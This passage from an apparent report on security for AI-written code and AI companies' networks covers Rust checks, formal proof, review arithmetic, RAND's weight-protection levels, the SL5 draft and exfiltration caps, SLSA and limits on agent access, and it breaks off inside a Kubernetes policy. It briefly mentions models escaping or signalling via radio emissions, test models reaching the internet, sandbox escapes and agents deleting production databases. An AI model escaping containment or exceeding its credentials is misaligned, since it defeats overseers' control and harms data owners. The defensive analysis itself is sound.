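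One of Bun's regressions shows the benefit of Rust's checks. Claude had left a temporary value in the code that stores file names, so the program set aside far too little space for them. This exposed an old bug, copied from the Zig version, that could make the program write just past the end of that space. Rust's checks stopped the program with an error message. Without them, it might have overwritten other data, which attackers can exploit.

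Programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections inside blocks marked "unsafe", and they need to do so when calling libraries written in C or C++. About 4% of Bun's code is in such blocks. The compiler could not catch the closing-connection error that the AI reviewer found, because it could not know what the outside library would do with the memory. Since unsafe blocks are marked, reviewers can concentrate on about 27,000 lines rather than all 780,000.

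The security benefit of rewriting code in a memory-safe language depends on the language a company is leaving. GitHub's old code was in TypeScript, which already manages memory, so its rewrite probably improved security less than Bun's. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent path traversal, missing permission checks or overly broad cloud roles. Those are the flaws that AI agents most often introduce in web services and infrastructure, where little of the code was ever in C.

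### Formal proof

The checks described so far look for flaws and may miss some, but a formal proof can show that a program has no flaws of a given kind. Someone first writes a precise statement of what the program must always do, such as "every file the service returns belongs to the customer who asked for it". A person or a model then writes a proof that the code satisfies this statement for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. A proof of the example statement would rule out both the path traversal flaw and a missing permission check.

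Formal proof suits AI well because the checker rejects wrong proofs no matter who wrote them, even if a model produces a thousand. Formal proof has been rare because it often takes much more labor than writing the program, but AI is reducing that labor quickly. Anthropic reports that its newest models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The original proof is more than 100 pages long and depends on decades of other mathematics.

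Proving software correct requires a specification of what it should do. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but nobody has written down everything a large cloud service should and shouldn't do. If the specification doesn't cover deleted files, a program that returns them can still pass. People must therefore review the specifications, but these can be far shorter than the code.

A proof also covers only what it describes. Aitel and Geer discuss Spectre, a vulnerability revealed in 2018. Processors guess what a program will do next and start that work early, which let attackers read private data. Each piece of software and hardware behaved as its designers intended. A proof about the software alone would have been correct but would not have prevented the attack.

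### Finding and patching old flaws

AI can also make software safer by finding mistakes that people left in it. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos models helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, some of them up to 20 years old. Firefox's code is public, so human reviewers had two decades to find the oldest ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the same family of models has helped defenders secure critical software through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that the November version is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

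Similarly, while Cognition was preparing FrontierCode, one of its agents checked a task based on a real change and found a vulnerability in the code that the project had accepted. A person confirmed it, and Cognition told the maintainers.

These results are strong evidence that AI can find flaws that human review misses, but it is less clear how much safer fixing those flaws makes the software. Aitel and Geer point out that this depends on how many flaws there are. Removing 271 serious flaws from Firefox would leave little for an attacker if it had 300, but plenty if it had 10,000. One way to estimate how many remain is to have a different model search the same code independently. If it finds mostly the same flaws, few probably remain.

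Finding a flaw helps only if users install the fix in time. Aitel and Geer warn that AI can compare a program before and after a patch and identify the flaw, so attackers can use each published fix to target anyone who hasn't installed it. An AI company can update its own servers within hours, but it also depends on outside software, such as the forum program that Hacktron exploited at OpenAI. As defenders find flaws faster, users will have to install more patches, and more urgently.

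### How many flaws get through

An example with invented numbers shows how these checks can work together. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a day, and 20 of them contain a security flaw. Its engineers can review 200 changes a day, and they catch 60% of the flaws in them. If they pick changes at random, the 200 they review will include four flawed ones on average. They will catch 2.4 of those, so 17.6 of the 20 flaws will get through.

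Adding an AI reviewer that reads every change and catches 70% of the flaws leaves six. If engineers then read a random 200 changes, those contain about a fifth of the six flaws. The engineers catch 60% of that fifth, or about 0.7, which leaves 5.3. They do better if they read the 200 riskiest changes instead, such as those that affect logins, access rights, network rules or unsafe code. If those changes contain 80% of the remaining flaws, or 4.8, the engineers catch about 2.9 and 3.1 get through.

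| Checks | Flaws that get through each day |
|---|---|
| Engineers review 200 random changes | 17.6 |
| AI reviews everything; engineers review 200 random changes | 5.3 |
| AI reviews everything; engineers review the 200 riskiest changes | 3.1 |
| The same, but the AI reviewer catches only 40% | 6.2 |

In the last row, the reviewer shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and twice as many flaws get through as in the row above. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing the code with a model from another developer, though models trained on much the same public code may still make some of the same mistakes.

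The calculation also assumes that engineers and the AI reviewer miss flaws independently, so engineers catch 60% of the flaws the AI missed, the same share as of any other flaws. The flaws that get past the AI are probably harder to spot than average. If engineers caught only 30% of them, 4.6 flaws would get through instead of 3.1. Engineers could also catch more than 60%, if they are good at noticing violations of unwritten rules that models overlook.

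Fixes sometimes introduce new flaws. In the 70% case, the AI reviewer catches 14 flaws a day. If one fix in five introduced a new flaw, which is close to the highest rate in Surikov's experiment, the fixes would add almost three flaws a day. That would nearly double the number that get through, unless something also checked the fixes.

Human review matters less as output grows. If the company made 8,000 changes a day with the same proportion of flaws, its engineers could still read only 200, or 2.5%. If they picked those at random, about 47 flaws a day would get through instead of 5.3. To get back to 5.3 without hiring more engineers, the AI reviewer would have to catch about 97% of all flaws.

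## Security standards for AI companies' networks and data centers

Some flaws will reach production however carefully a company checks its code, so its networks and data centers have to limit what an attacker can do with those flaws. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels and lists the controls a company would need at each. A 2026 draft, the SL5 Standard, adds detail for the top level. Government standards for ordinary computer systems include much of the same material.

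### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND first listed the ways an attacker might steal model weights. For most of them, it found a real attack that had used the method. It included a few others because the experts it interviewed knew of secret cases or expected such attacks soon.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company has not patched |
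| Using other people's credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Going around the main defenses | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacking the AI software or model | 5 | Training a copycat model on the original's answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
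| Getting physical access | 7 | Plugging a malicious device into a server |
| Going through suppliers | 3 | Tampering with an outside package |
| Using people | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The experts also estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defenses. They gave attackers in the same class as crime syndicates a 60% to 80% chance of getting help through bribery or persuasion. They put the chance of successfully training someone to get hired at the company at 20% or less for that class, but above 80% for the most capable states. Eight of the 38 routes are practical only for states, so a company that defends itself against criminals may have no protection against those eight. Other routes are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

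### What each level adds

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table shows the main additions that protect the weights.

| Level | Where the company keeps the weights | How people and programs reach them | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in cloud providers' data centers | Only relevant staff have access, and a log records it | Not specified |
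| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | Staff log in with hardware keys | Not specified |
| SL3 | In a few central locations, on machines that no other company shares | Narrow interfaces make copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | In separate setups with hardware limits on outgoing data | All outside connections go through simple, special-purpose hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network or in tamperproof modules | Nobody works on the system alone | 8 |

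The narrow interfaces at SL3 matter because anyone who can open the weights file can copy it. A researcher can instead send text to a program that holds the weights and get text back. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. Even a function that reports a single weight would let a researcher reassemble the whole model by calling it billions of times.

SL3 also limits how many people have more flexible access. RAND suggests at most 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered that unnecessary or impossible. Good interfaces make it easier to restrict access, because they let more researchers use a model without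 being able to copy it.

Several controls guard against insiders, or outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. At SL3, a company checks every employee's background, screens people with access to sensitive systems every six months, and requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the weight interface take effect. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight, before anyone noticed.

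RAND also assigns each of the first four levels a stage of "zero trust", a design in which systems check the user, the device and the permission behind every request. Older designs trusted anything already inside the company's network. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, divides progress toward zero trust into four stages, from "traditional" to "optimal", and RAND expects a company to reach the optimal stage by SL4.

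Some of RAND's numbers are outdated. SL3 gives a company two days to install critical updates on employees' devices and seven days on production systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that attackers now need only about ten hours to exploit a new flaw. If so, a company could meet RAND's deadlines and still patch too late. RAND's staffing figures are less dated, and they are one of the few public benchmarks for security spending. An SL3 company should have at least two dozen security staff or 5% of its workforce, whichever is larger, and an SL4 company should have about 100.

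Sharing hardware is a growing concern as companies rent more data centers. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company doesn't need to hack Silicon Valley if it can rent a neighboring server. RAND's SL3 would keep other customers off the machines that hold the model weights, and SL4 would also keep them out of the room. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to developers, notes that attackers can also manipulate the control systems that data centers depend on. An attacker who can shut off the cooling, for example, can stop a training run without access to the model.

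The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable, and SL4 requires it where it is available. It keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a chip that runs only code the company has approved. An attacker who controls the rest of the server then sees only encrypted data. The technology was immature in 2024 and still has gaps. A related idea is to make weights usable only on approved machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company OPAQUE has published an open standard for doing so, but that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

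### How long a capped link delays a thief

A cap on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the theft. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the link. One of RAND's options for SL3 is a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. For a one-terabyte model, that gives

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2,500,000 hours

or about 285 years.

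However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model still works fairly well with each weight stored in 4 bits, which would shrink a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of parts that specialize in different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions would shrink one terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes.

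| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (62.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second, for comparison | 28 hours | Under 2 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (an SL3 option) | 285 years | 18 years |
| 5% of the weights' size per year (SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |
| 50 gigabytes per month (isolated network at SL5) | 20 months | 5 weeks |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is the loosest of RAND's three. SL5 relies more on human review, since several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. The SL4 limit applies continuously without review, so it has to be tight enough on its own. RAND recommends treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size. That would reduce the SL4 limit to five gigabytes a year, and transferring a copy of the reduced size would take more than 12 years.

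The experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought companies could adopt them without much inconvenience, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work and wouldn't stop thieves anyway. How much the caps interfere seems to depend on the work. Under the looser SL4 limit of 50 gigabytes a year, a researcher who only needs test scores would hardly notice the cap, but a data center serving millions of people could not operate. The limit averages about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens, which is enough to serve only eight customers at once if each receives 50 tokens per second.

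If a company gives each server its own copy of the weights and its own cap, an attacker who breaks into 100 servers could take a different part of the model from each and have a full copy in about ten weeks. Caps are therefore most useful for models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most dangerous ones.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The draft, published in March 2026, is meant to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and let them switch to it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to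 the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance for a particular use. This one covers 43 controls in 10 families, including 11 controls on protecting systems and communications and 9 on managing suppliers. The draft leaves out many other controls that SL5 would need, because it concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff that take years to prepare. A company can't add shielding to a finished data center or a security feature to a finished chip as quickly as it can update software.

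One of the 43 controls prevents data from leaving. The standard puts training, research and internal use of the protected models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an attacker who has defeated every other defense can't copy the weights quickly. The draft leaves the speed limit as an open question. It suggests ways to send less data, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them.

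The enclaves would change how researchers work. Nobody could type code directly into one, because all code would first have to be tested and digitally signed. Experiments that AI models design and run would take place outside the enclaves, on confined machines. Enclaves could not connect directly to each other over a network, so staff would have to carry large files between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, at least with current methods.

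A second control requires two people to authorize sensitive operations, such as those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. A company can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. For operations on the weights, at least one person must be a custodian from the highest of five staff tiers. Custodians go through interviews and background checks modeled on those for US government clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 months.

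Private vetting is a weak point because a company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. The draft leaves open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. This supports the view in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) that the federal government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

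A third control covers what companies buy. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, and an advanced model might learn to send messages this way. The standard calls for metal racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Purchase contracts must also require AI chips to protect their own memory from the computers that host them. Chip makers have to include this protection in the chip's design, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 to ask for it will be years too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks.

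The most obvious objection is that SL5 would slow research. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a company could run models for customers at all under SL5. The draft mostly avoids the problem by assuming that the most valuable models will soon earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. If that is wrong, a company would have to choose between SL5 and much of its revenue. Thiergart also suggested making AI systems radically simpler so that there is less to attack. This might reduce the burden, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for a whole training system.

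The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether this would provide meaningful assurance. It has no specific controls for misaligned AI models, although many defenses against spies would also make it harder for a model to escape.

### Research secrets need different controls

None of these caps would do much to protect research secrets, because even at 400 kilobytes an hour, an attacker could steal a page of text in under 30 seconds.

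Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which research secrets can leak. Their five levels of protection build on RAND's levels for protecting model weights, partly because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, segmentation, checks on suppliers, and a program to detect insider threats. The top two would involve shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

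From the second level up, the main principle is compartmentalization, which means that each person learns only the secrets their own work requires. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they know. If all of them know a certain technique, the chance that it leaks within a year is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If only 50 know it, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why sharing less can help more than making each researcher slightly more careful.

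Much of AI research depends on people combining ideas, and compartments also prevent that, so Thiergart's objection to strict secrecy applies here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply over secrets than over weights, because secrets come up in everyday conversations. A company could limit the damage by protecting only its few most valuable techniques this way and sharing the rest freely. That would still improve on the situation Thiergart describes at Google, where an engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

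### General standards and new ones for AI

AI companies can secure most of their systems using existing standards. SP 800-53 comes with three sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. The moderate baseline includes least privilege, lists of approved software and blocking network traffic by default.

NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) introduced the project in the webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*. DHInsights lists five planned overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The single-agent overlay covers coding assistants that act on their own inside a company's systems, so it could apply to much of how AI companies now write software. In its January outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumed that organizations had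 already implemented the moderate baseline. The overlays add to ordinary security, so a company without that baseline would get little from them.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and less technical. It applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. The European standards body ETSI has a baseline for AI security, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include tracking models and data, securing the infrastructure, and monitoring how the system behaves. Unlike RAND's levels, neither document specifies which class of attacker a company should be able to stop. They are more useful to a bank adopting AI than to a company guarding a frontier model against spies.

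Ordinary security standards appear to cover most of what AI systems need. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares SP 800-53 with 243 requirements for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. On average, SP 800-53's general controls cover about 74% of each requirement. They cover 198 of the 243 fully or substantially, and only two weakly. The percentages are expert judgments about how well the two documents match, so they don't measure how secure a company would be.

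### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

Almost all these controls depend on encryption, and part of it now needs replacing. When two computers connect, they usually agree on a key using methods that rely on mathematical problems too hard for ordinary computers, such as factoring a very large number. A large quantum computer could solve these problems. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer, and NIST published its first three standards for it in August 2024.

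AI models, as well as quantum computers, now pose a danger to cryptography. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

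To make the switch, a company first has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including in software and equipment from suppliers. It makes sense to start with the methods for agreeing on keys, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the method is broken. This risk matters more for customers' conversations, which may stay sensitive for decades, than for the weights of a model that will be out of date in two years. Digital signatures come next, because someone who can forge them can pass off malware as a genuine update.

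The SL5 Standard needs revision because its March draft doesn't mention post-quantum cryptography. The standard requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between buildings, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. But if both devices use the same weak algorithm, an attacker can break both in the same way. The standard also requires AI chips to accept only software signed with keys that the manufacturer built into the hardware. If those signatures use a weak method, the AI company may have to replace the chips, so it should settle the signature method before ordering them.

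### Which controls would have stopped the known failures

The table matches each failure in the breach record with the least demanding standard that would have addressed it. A standard can only help protect the systems a company applies it to, and RAND wrote many of its controls only for systems connected with the weights.

| Failure | Control that would have stopped or limited it | Lowest standard that requires it |
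|---|---|---|
| Employees left keys in public code | Rules that keep secrets on internal systems | NIST low baseline; RAND SL1, with automatic enforcement at SL3 |
| A company published internal files by mistake | Private settings by default and regular checks of public systems | NIST low baseline; RAND SL2 |
| Outside software or a contractor gave attackers a way in | Security requirements and reviews for suppliers | NIST low baseline; RAND SL2 |
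| A stolen account opened company code through a coding agent | Least privilege for people and their agents | NIST moderate baseline; RAND SL1 |
| Employees' devices installed a poisoned package | Security review before new software runs | RAND SL4 |
| Models under test reached the internet | A default block on outgoing traffic | NIST moderate baseline |
| Staff let tests resume after warnings | Clear procedures for handling alerts | NIST low baseline; RAND SL2 |
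| An insider hid a recording device (alleged) | A program to detect insider threats | RAND SL3 |

Only the poisoned package requires defenses above SL3, and even SL4 might not have been enough. SL4 requires proof of how suppliers built their software, but the TanStack attackers had taken over the genuine release process, so their malware had a legitimate origin. Waiting a day before installing new versions might have worked better. Mistral's malicious packages, for example, were online for only about three hours. This delay conflicts with the rule to install critical updates quickly, so a company would need a faster review for urgent fixes.

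Ordinary security practice would probably have prevented most of the other failures. This supports the critics' claim that the companies left easily fixed gaps open, but it weakens the case that preventing similar incidents requires unusual new standards. The security reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so both should already have had most of the controls in the table. They probably did have them on many systems. OpenAI's monitoring tool covered most of its internal coding agents but not the tests that went wrong, and Anthropic's misconfigured publishing system was far removed from the systems that hold its model weights.

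A company can therefore satisfy a checklist and still leave an important system unprotected. RAND calls its own lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants skilled outsiders to attack the defenses at SL3 and above. SL4 includes an especially easy test that a company could adopt immediately, without the rest of SL4. Software inside the protected area constantly tries to contact the internet, and if it ever succeeds, the company knows the isolation has failed. The same test in Anthropic's supposedly sealed evaluation machines would have revealed the open connection before Claude found it.

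Past breaches are not evidence that ordinary security practice is enough against states. The known intruders were mostly criminals, hired or volunteer researchers, and AI models, and none is known to have used the eight attack routes that only states can manage. A company that closed every gap in the table would be much harder to break into, but a state could still place a trained spy on its staff or tamper with its chips before delivery.

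## Secure development standards for AI-generated code

Network controls limit the damage from flaws that have already reached production. Secure development standards aim to catch those flaws earlier by setting rules for how a team writes, reviews, builds and releases software. Most of these rules were developed when a person wrote every change and could explain it. Some work just as well when a model writes the code, but others lose much of their value if nobody has read it.

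### NIST's Secure Software Development Framework

The broadest standard is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST publishes as SP 800-218. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision that was open for comment until the end of January 2026. NIST's web page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, updated in April, still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as final.

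A team that follows the draft keeps its development, test and production systems apart and gives development systems only the internet access they need. It ties every change to an individual account and takes outside packages from a vetted store. When it finds a vulnerability, it looks for the root cause and for similar mistakes elsewhere. These practices cover configuration files as well as programs. The draft adds a practice on reliable updates, which includes releasing updates in stages and returning to the last working version if one fails.

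The framework describes results and leaves the methods to each organization, which makes it suitable for any technology but hard to enforce. For example, Booth and colleagues define code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as using tools to find problems. Each organization decides whether to use one or both, so a company could follow the framework even if no person read most of its code.

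Other parts of the draft are written as if a person wrote the code. In one example, developers review their own code in addition to any review by others. An engineer who only described a feature to an agent may never review the code it writes. The draft's practices don't mention AI-generated code.

SP 800-218A, a supplement that NIST finalized in July 2024, adds practices for developing AI models. It therefore applies to how Anthropic trains Claude, not to the software that Claude writes.

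### Signed provenance and the two-person rule

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software from tampering between the author and the user. Its Build track has three levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the company built each package. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which exposes any tampering after the build. Level 3 requires the build service to also resist tampering during the build.

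The build service fetches one exact version of the source, builds the program and calculates its fingerprint. It then signs a statement that links the fingerprint to the source, and servers can check this statement before they run the program.

Provenance works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the code, but it doesn't measure the code's quality. A program with a path traversal flaw can have perfect provenance. SLSA explicitly does not cover whether the developers followed secure coding practices.

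Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) extended the standard to how teams write and review code through its *Source* track, which has four levels. The first requires version control, the second a reliable history of changes, and the third continuous enforcement of the company's own technical rules. The fourth requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code.

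SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval doesn't count toward the two-person rule. A company may exempt a "trusted robot" from that rule, but SLSA's examples are simple tools that update packages or move code between repositories. SLSA also requires that no one be able to change such a robot's code alone. This is a good safeguard for a simple tool, whose code determines what it does, but a weak one for a coding agent, because the agent's behavior also depends on its prompt and whatever it reads.

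Under the two-person rule, the two people can be the person who uploads a change and one reviewer. If an AI agent writes a change and an engineer uploads it from a personal account, the engineer counts as the first person and a colleague who clicks "approve" counts as the second. The change then meets the rule even if neither has read it. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover the security-relevant parts of the code.

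An example with invented figures shows what the company loses. Suppose programmers notice half of their own flaws when they write code by hand, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of the rest. One flaw in five gets through. If an agent's draft has just as many flaws and the engineer doesn't read it, only the reviewer checks the code, and two in five get through. If the reviewer also skims the change and catches only 10%, nine in ten get through. The company's records list the same engineer and reviewer in all three cases.

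### Ingredient lists, product tests and instructions for assistants

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, like the ingredients on a food label. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a package, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains it. Booth and colleagues recommend updating the SBOM whenever a component changes. But an SBOM doesn't show whether a package is safe. If an agent installs malware published under a package name that a model invented, the SBOM will list it like any other component. An SBOM also doesn't assess the new code that agents write to join packages together.

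OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes the Application Security Verification Standard. It sets requirements for the finished application, so it applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A tester checks, for example, that the application validates what users type and that each user can reach only the data meant for them. The second test can reveal permission checks that an agent left out, as agents often do, but only if someone has specified which data each user may see.

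The Open Source Security Foundation's guide, OpenSSF (2025), provides sample instructions that developers can give coding assistants. They include keeping passwords out of code, following least privilege, and identifying container images by fingerprint instead of a label such as "latest". *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* (Balter and Wheeler, 2025) explains that models learned from code, much of it insecure, so developers have to ask for security. OpenSSF (2025) recommends using only the instructions that fit the project, because irrelevant ones can lead the model to write unnecessary or incorrect code.

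The guide generally advises against telling a model to act as a security expert, because this made the code worse in some experiments. Bruni and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect may depend on the model and the task. Advice about specific weaknesses has better support. Surikov describes a study by Aldosari and Aldawsari in which such advice improved security by up to 77% across four languages.

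One sample instruction tells the model to "run or simulate" scanners until its code passes. This is risky because a simulated scan is only the model's prediction of what the scanner would report, so a company should run the real one. Instructions can make mistakes less common, but a model may not follow them, so other checks are still necessary.

| Standard | What it makes a team do | What it assumes about the author |
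|---|---|---|
| SSDF | Control changes, check code, fix root causes | Mostly a person, though tools may replace human review |
| SP 800-218A | Develop AI models securely | Covers the model, not the code it writes |
| SLSA Build | Prove which source a program came from | Nothing |
| SLSA Source, level 4 | Get two people's agreement to each change | Two humans take part, but neither must have written the code |
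| SBOM | List a program's components | Nothing |
| OWASP's verification standard | Test the finished application | Nothing |
| OpenSSF guide | Give the assistant security instructions | A model writes the code |

### Official guidance in 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports a March 2026 speech in which Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers of AI coding tools must train them not to introduce vulnerabilities. Horne also saw a "huge opportunity" to replace hand-written software that is "consistently vulnerable".

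ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports NCSC research showing that the number of defects per line of code has stayed about the same, while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. If both trends continue, the number of defects will double at the same rate, even without the extra code that AI produces. An NCSC blog post warned that AI-generated code currently poses "intolerable risks" for many organizations. The Record reports that the agency expected more companies to use AI to build software in-house instead of subscribing to it. Some of those companies will have little experience of securing their own code.

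On May 1, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which covers all kinds of AI agents, including those that write code. The Australian agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Biometric Update reports that the guidance advises against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

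Frontier AI companies are already far from following this advice. In the month the guidance came out, Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The companies could reply that the agencies wrote the guidance for organizations with less experience of agents. Still, a company that departs from the advice needs stronger limits on what its agents can do, and most of the rules proposed below set such limits.

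### Recording the model and naming an owner

The French and German cybersecurity agencies suggested labeling AI-generated code and recording which tools produced it, according to the OpenSSF guide. If a company learns that one version of a model often makes a certain mistake, it can then search all the code that version wrote. It could also compare the flaws in its AI and human code, which outside researchers have struggled to do. *The VibeSec Reckoning* cites a security vendor's estimate that AI-generated code causes one in five breaches at companies, but nobody can check that figure without reliable records of which code AI wrote.

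Recording which model generated the code takes little effort if the coding tool does it automatically. SLSA already lets a company attach its own properties to each version of its source, as long as their names begin with ORG_SOURCE_. The label becomes less accurate once people edit the code, and no study has shown that labels reduce flaws. If the label also triggered stricter review, engineers would have a reason to remove it.

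A second proposal is that every change should have a named human owner. Red Hat advises that developers own the code they write with AI and that managers enforce this. Willison (2025), in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, argues that developers must be accountable for the code they produce. The draft SSDF has a looser rule, in which a group or team, rather than one named person, owns each project's code and approves changes that others make.

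Naming an owner gives the company someone to call when the code fails, but it doesn't ensure that the owner understands the code. Lawfare points out that people who "vibe code" accept software without needing to know how or why it works. An engineer whose output has grown eightfold may own eight times as much code and understand less of it. Evidence that naming owners reduces vulnerabilities is also lacking. Limiting how much code one person can own would make the rule more meaningful, but the company would lose some of the speed that AI provides.

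### Limiting what an agent can reach

The May guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys and certificates, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The company can then tell from its logs whether an engineer or an agent took an action. It can also give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer, and cut off the agent's access without locking the engineer out. At Amazon, by contrast, coding agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them.

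The main drawback of separate identities is having to manage many more accounts. They also increase the amount of review needed under SLSA's two-person rule. When an agent uploads a change from its own account, it doesn't count as one of the two trusted people, so two people must review the change instead of one. In the earlier example, engineers who could review 200 changes a day would get through only 100. Teams will be tempted to let agents use engineers' accounts, which defeats the purpose of separate identities.

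Agents should also have no credentials that can destroy production data, as the data losses at PocketOS and on Grigorev's course platform show. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want people to approve high-impact actions, and deleting a database surely qualifies. Nobody has tested the rule in a controlled experiment, but an agent can't delete data if its credentials don't allow it.

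The rule has to cover credentials the agent can find as well as those it receives. PocketOS's agent found its token while working on something else. *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development (LFEL1012)*, a set of course slides, recommends keeping keys and production databases out of development systems as far as possible. This makes some bugs harder to reproduce, because developers have to work with invented data. An engineer must also be available when a deletion is necessary.

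### Rules that software can enforce

Many configuration mistakes are easy to describe precisely, so software can reject them. For example, this Kubernetes rule refuses any deployment that has a privileged container or identifies an image only by a label:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: safer-deployments
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
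  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
      !(has(c.securityContext) &&
      has(c.securityContext.privileged) &&
      c.securityContext.privileged))
    message: "Privileged containers are not allowed."
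  - expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
      c.image.contains("@sha256:"))
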